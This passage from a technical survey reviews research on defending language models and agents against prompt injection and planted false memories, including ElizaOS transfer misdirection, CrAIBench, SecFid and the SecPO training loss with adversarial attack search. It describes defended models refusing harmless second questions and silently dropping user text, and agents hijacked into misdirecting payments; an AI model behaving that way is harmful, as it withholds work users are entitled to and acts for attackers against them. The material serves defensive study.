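| Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | 70.2% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 72.2% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy, ToolE | 71.1% | 70.7% | 52.6% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| ASR, OI-Bench | 18.3% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| ASR, HelpSteer2 | 17.8% | 18.8% | 30.8% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
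| ASR, ToolE | 13.0% | 25.8% | 37.8% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

DPO caused no visible loss on clean questions. Its gain of 1.8 points on OI-Bench amounts to about 12 questions out of 652, which could easily be chance. The fall in ASR from 18.3% to 15.4% is also small, and some of it may only reflect steadier answers.

ToolE provides better evidence because the directives did lower the undefended model's accuracy there, by 7.3 points. DPO reduced the loss to 4.4 points and PPO reduced it to 2.2. PPO's advantage fits the earlier observation that DPO never evaluates what the model itself has begun to write, although the two methods also had different training signals here.

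The paper reports conflicting results for the defensive prompt. In the table, the prompt makes the model far more vulnerable, but in the appendix the same prompt slightly lowers Qwen3-8B's ASR on all three groups of questions, for example from 13.3% to 11.1% on HellaSwag. The paper does not explain the difference. Under either set of results, developers could not rely on the prompt for much protection.

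The training data and the tests used the same 16 directives, so these results don't show that the DPO model would resist a new kind of directive. Its resistance to familiar directives did carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Liou and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack, and say they were not looking for the strongest possible option.

### False memories in an agent's history

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied an attack they call memory injection, in which an attacker plants false memories in an agent's record of past conversations and actions. It is one form of "context manipulation", their term for attacks on anything an agent reads, which also covers prompt injection.

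Their main case is ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. It stores conversations from every user and platform in one shared memory, so an attacker may only need to be able to send the agent a message. In one demonstration, the agent showed no sign of trouble when an entry was planted through the chat service Discord, but the entry later made it misdirect a transfer that someone requested on X.

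To measure the problem, the team adapted AgentDojo into a benchmark called CrAIBench. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. They compared a standard system prompt with a security warning and with a prompt that tells the agent to ask the user before any transaction. All three also labelled retrieved text as data. Pooling the results across the benchmark's three groups of tasks gives these rates for two of the four models:

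| ASR, false memories | Standard prompt | Security warning | Ask for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-step | 94.5% | 76.6% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o, single-step | 99.2% | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, multi-step | 75.4% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single-step | 84.3% | 17.4% | 24.0% |

With nothing planted, GPT-4o completed 90% of the multi-step tasks under the standard prompt but only 19% under the confirmation prompt, probably because it stopped to ask for confirmation and the test had no user to reply.

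Patlan and colleagues conclude that false memories are much more dangerous than prompt injections. With the standard prompt, injections succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in under 2% of multi-step cases. But a transcript in the paper shows the false memory in a user message, whereas the injections were in tool output. User messages carry more authority than tool output, which may explain part of the gap. The injections also used a published AgentDojo template, which a newer model might recognise.

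### Fine-tuning against false memories

For the training defence, the team took 2,199 blockchain requests from a public dataset of tool calls and added versions with false memories. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary tool-calling tasks and had GPT-4o write brief reasoning for every task. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on this data.

The paper does not specify the training loss. It describes good reasoning for the model to learn from but does not mention rejected responses, so the method was most likely SFT. The study therefore provides evidence about fine-tuning in general but little evidence about DPO.

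On the single-step tasks, the ASR fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or from 103 successful attacks to two. Prompt-based defences on the same model stopped only about 30% of attacks. The share of attacked runs in which the model did what the user wanted rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. Before training, the agent must have carried out both the user's request and the attacker's in about 30% of runs.

The team did not report results for the fine-tuned model on multi-step tasks, and the single-step figure may not hold for them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the security warning cut the ASR by 67 points on single-step tasks but by only 25 on multi-step ones, so testing only on single-step tasks would have made the warning seem much more effective than it was. An agent that works through several steps has more chances to act on a false entry.

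It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned model still used its memory. The description suggests that only the attacked training examples contained stored entries, so the model could have learned to ignore its memory altogether. Such a model would still score well on the test, because the reported measures cover only clean runs and runs with false memories, which do not show whether it can act on a true memory. It would be safe from this attack, but its users would have to repeat their preferences every time.

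### Training to resist persuasion and to accept it

An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), shows what can happen when training rewards only resistance. It uses dialogues in which a partner disputes the model's answer to a trivia question. A model ends up repeating false claims if it gives way too easily, but it can't be corrected if it never gives way.

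They generated their preference pairs from conversations between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each turn, prompts made a model argue in different ways, or made it stubborn or agreeable, so the conversation branched into a tree. Each response $y$ then received the score

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the response gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that follow directly from it. A response scores well if it is right or if it leads the conversation to right answers later. When two alternative replies at the same point gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the chosen response.

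Some pairs therefore rewarded resisting persuasion, and others rewarded accepting it. The team trained one version of each model only on resistance pairs, another only on acceptance pairs, and a third on equal numbers of both. Training began with brief SFT on the chosen responses, followed by DPO.

In half the test cases, the model had given the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one, and in the other half the partner was right. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are averages over three training runs.

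| Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy | Partner wrong | Partner right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance almost eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It also did not help the 70B model keep its right answers, because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The two smaller models kept their right answers much more often after this training, but they became far worse at accepting corrections, and their overall accuracy fell.

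Testing only for resistance would have hidden the damage done by resistance-only training. When an adversary argued for false claims over several turns, the 70B model adopted 60.8% of them before training, 15.1% after resistance-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. In another test, a user expressed doubt about the model's answer. The resistance-only model's accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but the balanced model's accuracy stayed much higher, at about 73%.

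The DPO loss helps to explain the difference. Suppose the same two answers, to stay or to switch, occur in one dialogue where the partner is wrong and in another where the partner is right. If training shifts the odds towards staying by the same amount in both, the margins are $m$ and $-m$, and the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

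This is no better than the loss at the start of training, so the model can improve only by responding to what the partner says. If every pair rewards staying, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and the model can bring it close to zero by learning to stay whatever the partner says. A model trained only on directives it should refuse or memories it should disregard can take the same shortcut. To prevent this, the trainer has to include cases where the chosen answer follows the context.

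Such cases help only if the model can tell them apart. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. The probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the partner's correctly predicted, in about 96% of cases, whether it would switch. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference.

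That works for trivia, where a model has relevant knowledge of its own. It would do much less to protect an agent's memory, because training doesn't teach the model which account a user pays rent to, and a false entry can be as plausible as a true one. The agent needs evidence of where the entry came from. In the 2026 version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues therefore call for the surrounding software to check the origin and integrity of stored memories before an agent acts on them.

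## What defended models learn: surface cues and lost content

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one model only to resist persuasion, and it learned to keep its answer whatever its partner said. Defences against prompt injection can teach similar shortcuts, and the usual tests rarely reveal them. Two 2026 studies looked for such shortcuts. One gave defended models harmless inputs that resemble attacks, and the other checked whether a model's output still contained planted text that the model hadn't obeyed.

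### Harmless questions that go unanswered

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ (which uses SFT) and SecAlign (which uses DPO) on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested five external filters, which are classifiers that inspect a prompt before the model receives it. None of the inputs contained an attack. The figures below come from the January 2026 version of the paper.

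The main test puts two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asks for both answers. Li and colleagues count a question as refused if they cannot extract an answer to it. This covers explicit refusals, silence and answers in an unusable format.

| Questions without an answer | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MMLU, first question | 0.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3, MMLU, second question | 4.0% | 90.0% | 34.0% |
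| Llama-3, GPQA, first question | 0% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3, GPQA, second question | 8.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral, MMLU, first question | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral, MMLU, second question | 2.3% | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral, GPQA, first question | 24.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral, GPQA, second question | 16.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Li and colleagues' abstract reports a rise from below 10% to as high as 90%. These figures fit StruQ on Llama-3 and almost fit SecAlign on Mistral, so using DPO does not avoid the problem.

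The Llama-3 results are hard to interpret because of the prompt's layout. The system message asks for both answers, but the second question sits in a separate role that Meta-SecAlign reserves for untrusted data. A defended model that skips this question is doing roughly what its training rewarded, even though the trusted instruction authorised the question. In the Mistral prompt, both questions are part of one trusted instruction, so this complication doesn't arise. On MMLU, the Mistral model trained with SecAlign answered almost every first question but only about one in ten second questions. This supports the earlier suspicion that SecAlign had taught Mistral to answer the first instruction and ignore later ones.

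The undefended figures may not be a fair baseline, because an appendix suggests they come from questions asked one at a time. Another test avoids this problem by giving undefended Mistral and Mistral with StruQ the same 173 prompts, each with five MMLU questions. The undefended model's response rate stayed steady across the five questions, while the StruQ model's dropped sharply from the second question on. For SecAlign, the contrast between the first and second questions is strong evidence even without a baseline.

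### Suspicious words and unfamiliar topics

The second test checks whether words that are common in attacks, such as "override", lead models to flag harmless prompts. Li and colleagues asked each model whether a prompt was an injection, and counted a "yes" to a harmless prompt as a false refusal. They compared about 4,000 ordinary safe prompts with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words.

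A single word raised the false refusal rate of LakeraGuard, an external filter, from 9.1% to 58.5%, and this is the source of the abstract's figure of "up to 50%". The fine-tuned models reacted much less. On the 113 prompts with trigger words, Llama-3 with SecAlign had a false refusal rate of 15.9%, compared with 7.1% for undefended Llama-3. Mistral with SecAlign had no false refusals. With StruQ, the rates were 12.4% for Llama-3 and 15.0% for Mistral.

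Even for LakeraGuard, the words explain only part of the rise. When Li and colleagues removed them from the same prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of them. The words mattered more to another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. The team did not run this check on the fine-tuned models. StruQ and SecAlign also don't train a model to classify prompts, so how the model classifies a prompt is weak evidence of whether it would carry out the task in that prompt.

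The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker. The abstract reports accuracy drops of up to 40% outside the subjects of the training data, but this number does not appear in the tables, where the largest fall in average accuracy is 18.8 points, for Llama-3 with StruQ. According to the paper, each prompt in this test contains one question, yet for three of the four defended models, the averages match those of the two-question test to within a tenth of a point. Much of the apparent topic effect is therefore probably due to models leaving a second question unanswered, as in the two-question test.

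Accuracy on first questions alone is a fairer measure. With SecAlign, it fell on MMLU from 68.0% to 55.0% for Llama-3 and from 45.5% to 30.8% for Mistral, but it did not fall on GPQA for either model. The MMLU losses in SecAlign's own tests were much smaller.

### Telling processed text from dropped text

Suppose a user wants product reviews translated into Spanish, and one review contains an instruction to call the product terrible. A model that obeys the instruction writes only that the product is terrible. A faithful translation includes the instruction in Spanish. But a model could also leave the instruction out, and a user who can't read the original wouldn't know. The omission and the faithful translation count as equally secure when measured by attack success rate.

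Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to distinguish them. Each instance has a trusted task, a clean document and a probe, which is a planted question with a distinctive answer. In one example, the task is to list the universities named in a passage. The passage names two, and the probe asks which state Stanford University is in. There are three possible results:

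- If "California" appears in the output, the model has obeyed the probe.
- If Stanford joins the list, the model has processed the probe as data.
- If the list contains only the original two universities, the model has dropped the probe.

A more common probe, such as a request to print a particular word, doesn't name a university. The correct list is the same whether the model processes the probe or drops it, so the test can detect only whether the model obeys the probe.

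The benchmark has 1,168 instances: 310 extraction tasks like this one, 307 counting tasks, 278 translations and 273 document edits. In a counting task, processing the probe raises the correct count by one. In translation and editing, the probe should reappear in the output, and a program checks whether the output is closer to a reference text with the probe or to one without it. On 99 translations, this method agreed with a human annotator 89.9% of the time. Two-thirds of the probes come with wording typical of attacks.

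Hermon and colleagues ran 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and gave each two scores:

$$\text{security} = 1 - P(\text{obeyed}), \qquad \text{fidelity} = 1 - P(\text{dropped}).$$

This definition of fidelity is lenient, because garbled output and output that only answers the planted question both get full credit. The share of probes that a model processes is often more informative.

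### What each defence does with the text

Four defences were available for Llama-3.1-8B. ASIDE and ISE change the architecture so that the model represents instructions and data differently. DefensiveTokens puts five special tokens in front of the input. The fourth, which the paper calls SecAlign, is the released Meta-SecAlign model.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Obeyed | Dropped | Processed | Unclassifiable |
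|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% | 5.5% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% | 13.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% | 31.5% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% | 8.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 6.7% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because a model may translate a question and also answer it.

Every defence made the model obey fewer probes and drop more. Meta-SecAlign processed more probes than the undefended model did, although its fidelity was much lower (73.9%, compared with 92.3%). Of the 574 probes that the undefended model had obeyed, Meta-SecAlign processed 54.0% and dropped 36.6%. Those 210 dropped probes were about two-thirds of everything it dropped. In these cases, the defence replaced a hijacked answer with an incomplete one, which most users would consider an improvement.

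DefensiveTokens did more damage, dropping about 627 probes. The undefended model had not obeyed roughly 280 of these and had dropped only 90 probes in total, so DefensiveTokens must have dropped many that the undefended model had handled acceptably. ASIDE's fidelity of 75.3% is misleading because nearly a third of its outputs were unclassifiable and the score counts all of them as faithful.

The losses were greatest when the task required the whole text. In editing tasks, the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign dropped 53.5% of the probes and the 70B version dropped 52.7%. In counting and extraction tasks, Meta-SecAlign dropped between 10% and 18%.

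A user can lose useful content when a model deletes a sentence, even if an attacker wrote it. A translator or editor has no authority to remove sentences silently, and someone investigating a suspicious email would need the part that the model left out. For ordinary text that merely contains a request, however, the loss may be smaller than the headline scores suggest, because wording typical of attacks made models drop more. Averaged over all 48 configurations, they dropped 10.7% of plain questions and 29.6% of questions that combined several attack phrases.

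Hermon and colleagues also planted probes in tool outputs in 252 agent scenarios adapted from InjecAgent. Meta-SecAlign raised Llama-3.3-70B's security from 72.2% to 98.0% but lowered its fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%. The defended model dropped 172 probes, 122 of them without indicating that it had left anything out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 118 but indicated the omission every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored 100% on security, and their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. All three did better than undefended Llama on both measures, so high security need not reduce fidelity.

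More reasoning also helped on the main benchmark. GPT-5.4's security rose from 74.0% to 94.9% at its highest reasoning setting, while its fidelity hardly changed (83.2% to 84.6%). Across seven commercial models, high reasoning effort raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by 0.9.

### What the training data rewards

Li and colleagues explain their results as shortcut learning. Let $z$ be the label that the defence is meant to learn, attack or harmless, and let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature of the prompt $x$, such as the position of a task. They expect a shortcut when

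$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the surface feature predicts the label well, a model can lower its training loss without learning anything about intent.

This account does not quite describe StruQ or SecAlign, because neither trains on such labels or teaches the model to refuse. But the argument still works if $z$ stands for which task the good response answers. In SecAlign's pairs, the planted instruction always comes after the real one, so the rule "answer the first instruction" always picks the chosen response. The markers around the trusted instruction would also identify it, but nothing in the data favours relying on them over position. Meta-SecAlign's varied placement of injections should weaken this shortcut, but Li and colleagues did not test that model.

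The chosen responses could also teach a model to drop text. In Meta-SecAlign, these are the undefended model's answers to the clean input. When the task is to translate or edit a document, the clean answer omits the planted text, which SecFid counts as dropping. For a task such as judging the sentiment of a review, the right answer is usually the same whether the model drops the planted text or processes it, so the preference pair doesn't favour dropping over processing. This fits the heavier losses in editing, although neither study tested the explanation by retraining a defence from the start with different chosen responses.

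Meta-SecAlign also made the 70B model much better at paraphrasing sentences that were themselves instructions. The two findings are compatible because the sentence was the only data in the paraphrasing test, so a model that dropped it would have had nothing to write.

### Why utility scores miss the damage

Chen and colleagues describe Meta-SecAlign's performance as commercial-grade, and its scores on general requests barely changed. These results are compatible with the losses in SecFid because the utility tests use clean inputs, which rarely contain instruction-like text. Exam benchmarks normally ask one question per prompt, so they would not reveal whether a model ignores a second question.

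An average score can also hide serious failures on a rare kind of input. Suppose 5% of the documents in a utility test contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the defence spoils the model's output for a quarter of them. The overall score would fall by only 1.25 points, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

A judge might not notice that a defended model has dropped content. In a research note, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), Hermon and colleagues point out that a translation with a missing sentence still reads fluently. For many other tasks, nobody can tell from the output whether the model left a passage out as irrelevant or suppressed it.

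A simple utility test catches cruder damage. In an informal experiment posted on LessWrong (*Your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you*), an independent researcher used DPO to train several models not to make tool calls requested by an attacker. Mistral-Nemo's resistance rose by 82 points, but its tool calls on 89 clean prompts fell from 65 to one. Llama-3.1-8B's resistance rose from 22.2% to 84.4%, and it still acted on every clean prompt.

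### Which mistake costs more

A developer may still prefer a defence that drops too much. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that keeping it is unsafe, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of a hijack and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of losing legitimate text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of $\alpha C_{\text{sec}}$, and dropping it costs $(1-\alpha)C_{\text{fid}}$ on average. Dropping is therefore better when

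$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a hijack does a payments agent 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence. The agent should then drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that losing a legitimate sentence does a translation service nine times as much harm as a hijack. The service should keep a passage unless that chance exceeds 90%, so one fixed threshold cannot suit both.

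The calculation assumes that a model that keeps the text risks obeying instructions in it. A model can avoid that risk by processing an instruction without following it, and a system can also ask the user or reduce the agent's permissions. An earlier abstract of *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* claimed that defences "inevitably impair" the processing of harmless instruction-like text. The published paper instead calls the tradeoff empirical, and its last experiment suggests that much of the loss is avoidable.

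### Training the model to keep the text

In that experiment, Hermon and colleagues continued training the 8B Meta-SecAlign model with DPO. They ranked responses that processed the probe highest, those that left it out second, and those that obeyed it last. Meta-SecAlign's training would have rewarded leaving the probe out, but here a response that does so is rejected when paired with one that processes the probe.

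They made 2,894 pairs from 754 examples of the counting, extraction and translation tasks. The benchmark's reference answers supplied 1,508 of the pairs. The other 1,386 included the model's own responses, mostly ones that already processed the probe, so that training would preserve its usual style. The reference model was Meta-SecAlign itself, $\beta$ was 0.1, and they trained for a single pass over the pairs.

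| | Obeyed | Dropped | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out counting, extraction and translation, before | 0% | 17.7% | 73.8% |
| Held-out counting, extraction and translation, after | 0% | 9.2% | 83.0% |
| Editing, before | 1.1% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Editing, after | 0.7% | 16.8% | 80.6% |

The held-out set has only 141 cases, so its improvement amounts to about 12 fewer dropped probes. Editing provides much stronger evidence because it has 273 cases, training included no editing examples, and the trained model dropped about as few probes as undefended Llama (16.1%). Li and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, adding harmless training examples that resemble attacks, but did not try it.

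The editing test used the same style of probe as the training data, so it shows transfer to a new task but does not test transfer to new kinds of planted text. Hermon and colleagues trained only one model this way and did not report its general utility or its resistance to adaptive attacks. The missing attack results matter because training a model to pay more attention to planted text could also make it easier to hijack. Fixed probes would be unlikely to reveal this because Meta-SecAlign already resisted nearly all of them.

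## SecPO: a changed reference model and training on stronger attacks

Adaptive attackers beat Meta-SecAlign in most cases. *SecPO*, a 2026 preprint by Chen and colleagues, attributes this to two parts of Meta-SecAlign's training: the DPO loss uses the undefended model, which obeys planted text, as its reference model, and the training attacks are too simple. SecPO changes the reference model and trains on attacks that a search has strengthened against the model itself. With both changes, the average success rate of three adaptive attacks fell from about 90% to about 10% on each of two models.

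### The trouble with DPO's reference model

DPO is derived from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. *SecAlign* presented the reference term simply as a limit on how far the model may deviate. This limit helps when the reference model behaves well, because it keeps training from damaging abilities the model already has. But in a defence against prompt injection, the training inputs contain planted text, and the reference model, which is undefended, often follows the instructions in that text. The penalty therefore discourages the change that the trainer wants. A lower $\beta$ would weaken the penalty, but it would also weaken the protection for the model's other abilities.

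A better reference would be a model that answers an injected input exactly as the undefended model answers the same input without the planted text. Chen and colleagues call this model an oracle. Nobody can run it on real traffic, because that would require knowing in advance which text an attacker planted. During training, though, the trainer planted the text and still has the clean input, so they can get the probability that the oracle gives to a stored answer by running the undefended model on that input.

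The same target follows from what a defender wants. Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean input, $x_{\text{inj}}$ the same input with planted text, and $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ the undefended model. To preserve utility, the trained model should answer clean inputs as before, so $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. To be secure, it should give the same answers with and without the planted text, so $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. Together these give

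$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

### Deriving the SecPO loss

The derivation repeats the one for DPO with the oracle in place of the reference model. For one injected input, training looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})}\big[r(x_{\text{inj}},y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\big].$$

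The same steps as before then yield the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big],$$

where the gain of an answer $y$ is now

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

In DPO, both terms of the gain use $x_{\text{inj}}$. SecPO replaces it with $x_{\text{clean}}$ only in the second term. The model in training still reads the planted text, the pair of answers is the same, and SecPO needs no more computation than DPO.

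Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, minimising this loss yields the model that maximises the objective. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which the better answer sometimes loses. In the training pairs, the answer to the real task always wins, and they concede that the theorem does not establish whether such pairs fit the assumption. When the same answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training does not settle at the ideal model. The theorem justifies the form of the loss, but how well it works has to be measured in experiments.

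### The invented example continued

In the dinosaur example, the undefended model read an input with a planted question and gave the remark about dinosaurs a much higher probability than the Python function. Without the planted question, it would be unlikely to mention dinosaurs. Suppose it gives the function a log-probability of −38 and the remark −110 on the clean input. The last column shows how strongly each model favours the function over the remark.

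| Log-probability | Chosen (the function) | Rejected (the remark) | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, injected input | −40 | −20 | −20 |
| Undefended model, clean input | −38 | −110 | 72 |
| Trained model, injected input | −42 | −120 | 78 |

Both losses compare the trained model's 78 with a figure from the undefended model. DPO compares it with −20, which gives a margin of 0.1 × (78 + 20) = 9.8. SecPO compares it with 72, which gives a margin of 0.1 × (78 − 72) = 0.6.

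The pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so the two losses update the same model very differently. The next table shows the pair at different points in training.

| State of the model on the injected input | Margin, DPO | Push, DPO | Margin, SecPO | Push, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0.50 | −9.2 | 0.9999 |
| Both answers equally likely | 2.0 | 0.12 | −7.2 | 0.999 |
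| End of training, as above | 9.8 | 0.00006 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

At the start of training, SecPO pushes only twice as hard as DPO, but the difference grows as the model improves. DPO's push has mostly gone by the time the two answers are equally likely, while SecPO's stays near full strength until the model approaches the undefended model's preference on the clean input. SecPO's push is still at 0.35 when DPO's has practically stopped.

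SecPO shares a weakness with DPO, because the chosen answer can still become less likely while the loss falls. In the example, the answer's log-probability ends at −42, although the undefended model gave it −38 on the clean input.

### Why a higher learning rate would not do the same

If SecPO simply pushes harder, a developer might expect the same result from DPO with a higher learning rate. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, shows why this would not work:

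$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log p_w - \log p_l\big].$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected answers on the injected input.

The reference probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the bracket and affect only $\sigma(-m)$. For any single pair, DPO and SecPO push in the same direction. They differ in how much each pair counts, and the difference depends on how far the planted text swayed the undefended model. If $s$ is the fall in the undefended model's preference for the chosen answer when the planted text is added, then

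$$m_{\text{SecPO}} = m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta s.$$

In the dinosaur example, $s$ is 72 − (−20) = 92, so the margins differ by 9.2. At the end of training, SecPO gives this pair more than 6,000 times as much weight as DPO does. For a weak injection that shifts the undefended model's preference by only 2, the margins differ by 0.2, and SecPO gives the pair at most 22% more weight. Raising DPO's learning rate would scale up the influence of both pairs by the same factor. An increase large enough to restore the dinosaur pair's influence would therefore multiply the weak pair's influence by thousands, which would probably wreck the model.

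These numbers are invented, and the actual size of the effect depends on the real values of $s$. Chen and colleagues observed that the extra weight was larger for planted tasks that specify a particular output than for open-ended ones, because a specific request makes the undefended model more likely to give the rejected answer. They also found that training moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a distance of 1.19 from the undefended model with DPO and 1.33 with SecPO, so SecPO did not work by moving the model much further overall.

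### Training against a search for stronger attacks

SecPO's second change is adversarial training, which involves searching for the most damaging attack. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign skipped this search because gradient methods were too slow. Chen and colleagues instead search with language models, using PAIR, a method other researchers developed for jailbreaking. The following loop runs for each batch of training examples.

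1. Start from a clean example and a planted task of the kind Meta-SecAlign uses, placed before or after the data.
2. A language model in the role of attacker proposes eight versions of the planted text.
3. The model in training answers the input with each version in place.
4. Another language model judges each answer from 1 to 10 by how far it goes towards the planted task, and suggests improvements to the attacker.
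5. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts per example, the trainer keeps the text with the highest score.
6. The trainer computes the SecPO loss on the input with that text and updates the weights. The next batch faces a search against the updated model.

The chosen and rejected responses come from the undefended model, as in Meta-SecAlign, and do not change during the search.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, eight of which only ran the model under attack. The search required about 4.6 million answers from the model in training over 19,157 examples. A commercial service supplied the attacker and the judge. The loop also needs a language model that will write attacks, which several recent commercial models refuse to do.

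Chen and colleagues rule out gradient attacks because they take too much compute, and say the fastest needs about one GPU-minute per example. That is roughly 320 GPU-hours for the whole dataset, but their own run used 288 GPU-hours plus the commercial service, so compute alone is not a decisive argument. They also tried a gradient method that needs less compute because it adjusts the numerical representation of the text instead of its words. Six versions of it, all trained with DPO, had attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0% on SEP, worse than the 1.8% of ordinary Meta-SecAlign. One of them also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from 46.5% to 25.9%. But this comparison used the fixed SEP attacks, so it is weak evidence about which method would best resist an adaptive attacker.

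Repeating the loop for a larger model would take much more compute, so the team trained Qwen3.6-27B on the strongest texts saved from the 8B run. This took seven hours on eight H200s and required no new search. Because the saved attacks target Llama's weaknesses rather than Qwen's, this run lacks the defining feature of adversarial training, which is that the attacks target the model being trained. It still uses much stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign did.

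During the 8B run, the search's scores were harder to raise against the SecPO model than against a model trained with DPO on the same budget. After about the 30th of roughly 75 updates, the search rarely found an effective attack on the SecPO model. The trainer uses the highest-scoring text whether or not it succeeds, so later in training, most of the stored attacks were probably failures. The model might have learned more from a stronger search at that point.

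### What each change contributes

Chen and colleagues added the two changes to Meta-SecAlign one after the other. They tested each model on 1,024 SEP cases with three adaptive attacks that were not used in training.

| ASR on SEP | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger training attacks | With the SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search (ASR@800) | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP (ASR@800) | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
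| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith (ten attempts) | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search (ASR@800) | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP (ASR@800) | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith (ten attempts) | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped against every attack, and the differences are far too large to be explained by the choice of 1,024 cases. On the 8B model, training on stronger attacks accounts for most of the drop in attack success under genetic search. On the 27B model, which was trained on attacks aimed at a different model, training on stronger attacks alone left the attack success rate at 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it by another 48 points.

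Nobody ran the adaptive attacks against a model trained with the SecPO loss on the old, simple attacks. The new loss might achieve a great deal by itself, or it might need strong training attacks to be effective. On fixed attacks against agents, the loss alone cut the success rate against Qwen3.6-27B from 2.2% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 4.8% to 1.1% on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent has to revise its plans as it reads new data. But Meta-SecAlign also looked secure against fixed attacks, so these results don't show how well the loss alone would resist adaptive ones.

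### Evidence from SecOPD

A related defence gives a partial answer. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, also take the undefended model's behaviour on the clean input as the target, but they apply it to one token at a time. The model in training writes its own answer $z$ to the injected input, and each token $z_t$ receives the score

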